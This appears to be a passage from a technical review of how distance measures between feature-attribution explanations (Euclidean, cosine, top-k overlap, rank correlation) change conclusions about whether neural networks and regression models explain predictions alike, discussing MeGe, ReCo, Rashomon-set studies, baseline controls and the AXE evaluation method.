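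The printed version is also extremely sensitive to outliers. If the largest of the 1,000 distances belongs to S≠, the threshold can be set just below it. Then 900 of the 999 distances below the threshold come from S₌, and the only distance above it comes from S≠. The score is 0.90 + 1 − 1 = 0.90, even if the two sets are otherwise indistinguishable. With the standard rates it is 0.01 (author's arithmetic). The printed formula would be very unlikely to give scores as low as 0.09 and 0.11, so the actual calculation probably used the standard rates.

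### Which findings survive a change of distance

Fel and colleagues report MeGe and ReCo for only one distance, so their results don't show whether 1-Lipschitz networks would also score better with another, such as the cosine distance. Later studies of other models give some idea of what to expect.

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) compares networks using four distances between their explanations. The networks come from Rashomon sets, which are sets of models that perform about equally well on a task but may compute different functions. To obtain these sets, Müller and colleagues trained 20 networks on news texts and 100 on each of three tables, varying only the initial weights. They kept every network whose accuracy was within 5 percentage points of the best, which left all 20 for the texts and 99, 100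 and 51 for the tables. The networks in each set gave nearly the same output probabilities.

They then compared the networks in pairs, using only inputs for which both predicted the same label. Two of the distances are Euclidean, one using signed scores and the other absolute scores. The other two are based on the overlap between the top k features, with k between 4 and 11, and one of them also requires shared features to have the same sign.

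The two kinds of distance usually gave very different results. With gradient-based explainers on the simpler tabular datasets, the Euclidean distances were small and varied little, while the top-k distances were large and varied widely. A researcher could report that the networks agree or that they disagree, depending on the distance used. The dataset and the explainer also affected which kind of distance was larger.

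These differences in level are weaker evidence than they seem, because Euclidean and top-k distances are on different scales, so a value of 0.2 on one is not comparable to 0.2 on the other. For LIME and KernelSHAP, Müller and colleagues divided the Euclidean distances by the largest one observed whenever they exceeded 1. For the gradient methods, they explained the output probability, whose gradient becomes very small when a network is confident. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, so it is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. The Euclidean distance between two confident networks' explanations can therefore be small only because all their scores are close to zero.

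Comparing how the distances rank pairs is more informative, and the ranking also depends on which distance is used. Müller and colleagues ranked the ten pairs of explainers for each network from most to least similar. The gradient and Integrated Gradients were the second most similar pair by Euclidean distance for every network on all three tables, but by top-k overlap they were typically the least similar pair on two of those tables. This comparison is between explainers rather than models, but nothing in the top-k and Euclidean formulas suggests that they would agree better on pairs of models.

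The Euclidean rankings were also more consistent across networks. The average Kendall correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.69 to 0.95 for the Euclidean distances and 0.57 to 0.73 for the top-k distances. These averages include only statistically significant correlations (about ±0.5 or stronger with ten pairs), so they probably overstate the consistency. The lowest average, 0.57, has a standard deviation of 0.38, which is possible only if some of the correlations are clearly negative. Higher consistency does not make the Euclidean distance better, since it may reflect stable differences in scale between explainers.

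Changing the threshold of a top-k distance has less effect than changing the kind of distance. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (September 2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues asked which source of randomness in training alters explanations the most. They trained groups of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. Within a group, the networks differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training data, only in dropout (the random switching-off of neurons during training), or in all three. The researchers compared explanations between pairs of networks that predicted the same class, using four explainers and the overlap of the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of features.

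The overlap depended on the threshold k, but the order of the four conditions stayed broadly the same. On the tabular data, explanations were generally least similar between networks that differed in initial weights alone or in all three respects. The conditions differed less on images. Some conditions with nearly equal overlap swapped places, but the main finding held across a fivefold change in k. The study did not test any other kind of distance.

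The levels are still hard to compare even within this family. The overlap expected by chance equals the threshold, so an overlap of 0.30 is 26 per cent of the way from chance to identity for the top 5 per cent of features, but only 7 per cent of the way for the top 25 per cent. For the top 10 per cent of features, the expected overlap of two random maps is 10 per cent whether the input has 3,072 values or 64, and having more values only reduces the variation around that figure. This conflicts with the suggestion by Apicella and colleagues that images show smaller differences partly because the top 10 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image contains 307 values, which would make accidental agreement more likely.

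*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) uses the cosine distance. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the results here come from its later revision. It fits logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The models vary in the strength of their regularization, a penalty on large coefficients. Fitting a model at each of 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data gives 10,000 models. Their average accuracy is 98.4 per cent, and strongly and weakly regularized models differ in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points.

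Cosine distance suits this comparison because it ignores the overall size of the scores. A strong penalty shrinks all the coefficients, so under a Euclidean distance two strongly regularized models would look alike just because their scores are small. Clustering the LIME explanations within each split produced a group of strongly regularized models and a group of weakly regularized ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.948 within the first group, 0.883 within the second and 0.830 between them.

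The cosine distance between the groups is only 0.17, but the average explanations at the two ends of the range share about 34 of their top 50 genes (a Jaccard overlap of 0.505). The gene HMGCS2 was in the strongly regularized group's top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits and never in the other group's. Both measures show that the explanations differ, but a biologist who saw only the cosine distance would probably underestimate how much the difference would change a published list of genes.

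The number of groups depends on the explainer. With LIME, the clustering found two groups in all 100 splits. With SHAP, it found three in 56 splits, two in 19 and four or more in 25. Bensmail therefore makes no claim about the number of groups and describes a gradual change as the penalty weakens.

### Controls for a comparison

Adding a second distance takes the least extra work of any control because it uses the existing attributions, whereas other controls require new attributions or new networks. Using one distance that depends on the size of the scores, such as the cosine, and another that depends on the top features would have revealed most of the conflicts above.

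Running the explainer repeatedly on the same network shows how much of a distance is sampling error. Müller and colleagues computed ten explanations for every input and measured the Euclidean distances between them. On a tabular dataset with 30 features, two KernelSHAP explanations of the same prediction were on average 0.45 apart with 50 samples and 0.21 apart with 125. With 25 samples, the default in the software they used, the average distance was about 83,000, probably because KernelSHAP fits a regression with one coefficient per feature, and 25 samples cannot determine 30 coefficients.

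The number of samples an explainer needs depends on the network as well as the dataset. Müller and colleagues considered an explainer stable for a given network once the next larger number of samples no longer halved the distance between runs. By this rule, Integrated Gradients needed from 25 to 300 steps on the news texts, depending on the network. A researcher who tunes the explainer on one network and applies it to another may therefore mistake sampling error in the second network's explanations for a difference between the networks. With 300 samples, the number Müller and colleagues used to compare networks, KernelSHAP explanations of the same network on the news texts were still 0.95 apart.

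Comparing retrained copies of one model shows how much of the distance comes from training itself. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement both between copies of the same model and between different models. For each of five tables, the researchers selected three well-performing models, trained each ten times on different parts of the data, and explained the results with SHAP. Explanations varied greatly with fewer than 128 training examples, but agreement between models improved as the data grew. On small datasets, a large distance between two models is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ, unless copies of each are much closer together.

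One of their two measures is a weighted cosine, which multiplies each absolute score by the feature's average importance to the model, to reduce the influence of unimportant features, whose order is often random. The plain cosine already gives such features little weight, so the weighting mainly magnifies disagreement about the most important features. For the earlier attributions (6, 3, 1, 0) and (3, 6, 1, 0), it lowers the similarity from 0.80 to 0.47 if the scores themselves serve as weights (author's arithmetic).

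Fel and colleagues report no baseline from networks trained on identical data. Any two of their networks share three of the four folds they train on, and if their initial weights also differ, each distance in S₌ reflects both that difference and the difference in training data. Apicella and colleagues found that initial weights alone can change explanations considerably, so they might account for much of a low MeGe score. Training a second network on the same four folds from different initial weights would measure their effect.

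With the cosine distance, a researcher can subtract such a baseline exactly. Let A and B be two groups of networks, for instance from two training procedures. Scale each attribution to length 1, and let μ_A and μ_B be the averages of the scaled attributions in each group. The distance between two scaled attributions u and v is 1 − u·v, so its expected value is 1 − μ_A·μ_B for one network from each group and 1 − ‖μ_A‖² for two separately trained networks from group A. It follows that

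d(A, B) − ½·(d(A, A′) + d(B, B′)) = ½·‖μ_A − μ_B‖²,

where each d is an expected distance and A′ and B′ are second networks from the same groups (author's derivation). The result is zero if both groups have the same average explanation, however much individual networks vary.

In Bensmail, the cosine distances are 0.052 and 0.117 within the two groups and 0.170 between them. The between-group distance therefore exceeds the average within-group distance by about 0.085, only half of the between-group distance. Even this excess is overstated, because the clustering chose the groups to be internally similar. Groups that a researcher defines in advance, such as by training procedure, avoid that bias.

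The number of networks limits the strength of such a comparison more than the number of images does. A simple test reassigns the networks to the two groups at random and counts how often the excess is at least as large as the one observed. Five networks per group allow 126 different divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. Three per group allow only ten, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold, however many images are used.

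All models also need to explain the same inputs, because differences between the inputs would otherwise add to the distance. Bensmail separates the effect of the models from that of the inputs by comparing explanations of one model on two sets of patients, of two models on the same patients, and of two models on different patients. Each comparison uses the same number of patients, because explanations averaged over fewer patients are noisier. When a published method for finding cancer markers was refitted on 20 resamples of the data, the models still disagreed when they explained the same patients, so the disagreement came from the models.

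The two explanations must also explain the same output, which is a less obvious requirement. A classifier with two classes computes a raw score for each class, but only the difference between the scores determines its prediction. Suppose one network computes the scores (−z, z) and another computes (−3z, −z), where z depends on the input. The difference is 2z in both cases, so the networks assign identical probabilities to every input, but the gradients of their second scores are exact opposites. The plain Spearman distance between these gradients is 2, while the distance 1 − |ρ| is 0 (author's example).

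This may occur in practice. Bensmail also trained neural networks that differed only in their random start, and for a minority of them, the explanations of one raw score pointed in the opposite direction to the rest. The absolute value in 1 − |ρ| would hide such a reversal whether or not the networks really differ. Explaining the probability or the difference between the two scores, instead of one raw score, removes the ambiguity and still shows genuine reversals. Fel and colleagues' formulas also use the raw score of a single class, so adding the same amount to every class's score could change the distances without changing any prediction.

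### When the predictions differ

Researchers also have to decide what to do with inputs for which two models give different answers. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, April 2026) presents a benchmark for a single network that excludes the corresponding cases, in which altering a photograph changes the predicted class. The benchmark alters photographs by rotation, shifting, brightness, noise or compression and measures how much the network's explanation changes, using SSIM, the Spearman correlation and the Jaccard overlap of the top 100 values.

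Their reason is that an attribution explains a particular prediction. If the network's prediction changes from "panda" to "bear", the explanation should change too, and that change should not count as instability in the explainer. In some conditions up to 99 per cent of the pairs involved a changed prediction, so Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also report how many pairs remain. Their combined score needs careful interpretation because it averages the three measures after rescaling the Spearman correlation to run from 0 to 1. Two unrelated maps have a rescaled correlation of 0.5, so they score about 0.17 even if the other two measures are zero.

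ReCo uses the cases that this benchmark discards, in which the predictions differ. Both approaches assume that different predictions should have different explanations. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar remove these cases so that they don't distort a measure of stability, whereas Fel and colleagues use them to test whether the explanations differ as expected. The two approaches are compatible because they measure different properties, but a single average over all inputs wouldn't measure either one.

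The assumption may not hold for heat maps. A handwritten 4 and a handwritten 9 can differ mainly in whether the top is closed. Two networks may both rely on that spot, yet one predicts a 4 and the other a 9. Their heat maps would then be nearly identical despite the different predictions, and ReCo would count this as an inconsistency. Signed attributions might reveal the difference, but if only the signs are reversed, 1 − |ρ| removes it.

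It is also unclear which class the two attributions explain. The formulas of Fel and colleagues use the score of a class c but do not specify c when the networks disagree. If each attribution explains its own network's prediction, the two concern different outputs, and some distance is expected, as it would be between attributions for two classes in a single network. If both explain the correct class, a large distance is a better sign that the networks use different evidence.

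Images that only one network classifies correctly are also likely to be harder than the rest. Explanations of hard images may be further apart for that reason alone, which would raise ReCo. Fel and colleagues could check this with the distances they already have. When the network that did not see an image classifies it correctly, some of the other four may be right and others wrong, in which case the image contributes distances to both S₌ and S≠. Comparing each such image's S₌ distances with its own S≠ distances would remove the effect of difficulty.

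Müller and colleagues discard the inputs on which two networks disagree separately for each pair, so pairs that often disagree are compared on fewer and probably easier inputs. Keeping only inputs on which all the networks agree would give every pair the same inputs, but it can discard many of them. In the experiments of Apicella and colleagues, at least two of the networks in a Rashomon set gave different predictions for up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images.

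Two networks can agree on the label even if one is 99 per cent certain and the other only 55 per cent. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention a stricter filter that would also limit the change in confidence, but they don't test its effect.

### Whether equally good models should have similar explanations

MeGe treats a small distance between correct networks as desirable. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (January 2026), Rawal, Delaney and colleagues argue instead that explanations help people choose between equally accurate models only if they bring out the models' differences. For example, one model may use a protected attribute such as race while another does not. An evaluation method that rewards similar explanations for both could hide this difference from a regulator who needs to know about it. Rawal and colleagues call the requirement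 that explanations depend on the model "model relativism", and they add that models with the same internal mechanism should receive the same explanation.

They mainly address evaluation against a fixed correct explanation, but their example also applies to distances. In it, two linear models with coefficients (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) make similar predictions. The first feature is 2.3 times as important as the second in one model and 1.7 times in the other. All six agreement measures of Krishna and colleagues depend only on the order and signs of the features, so they do not distinguish the two sets of coefficients. The ℓ1 distance between them is 0.2, and the cosine distance is 0.009 (author's arithmetic). It is debatable whether such a small difference should count, but rank distances also miss large differences of this kind.

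The conflict with MeGe comes partly from a difference in purpose. Fel and colleagues ask whether a training procedure produces models that decide on the same grounds when some of the data changes, so similar explanations are desirable. Rawal and colleagues want to choose one of several finished models, so they need to see how the explanations differ. The same distance can serve both purposes, as long as nobody treats a small value as a sign of quality in itself.

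Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a method that evaluates explanations without comparing them to a fixed correct one. For a given data point, AXE finds the other points most similar to it, using only the features the explanation ranks highest, and predicts the model's output from the outputs for those points. AXE rates an explanation as better when this prediction is more accurate. In their tests, AXE detected every attempt to disguise a discriminatory model by changing its behaviour on artificial inputs that explainers use but that do not occur in the data.

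However, the only information AXE uses about a model is its predictions on the dataset. If two networks make the same predictions there, any given explanation gets the same AXE score for both, even if they rely on different evidence, like the earlier pair in which one network recognizes the panda and the other the bamboo beside it. Rawal and colleagues' principles also conflict in this case. They require explanations to reflect different internal mechanisms, but also to ignore how models behave on inputs unlike the data. The panda and bamboo networks give different answers only on such inputs, so their explanations should be far apart under the first principle but close under the second. The first seems the better guide for a researcher who wants to know how a network will behave on photographs from a new source, where pandas and bamboo may no longer appear together.
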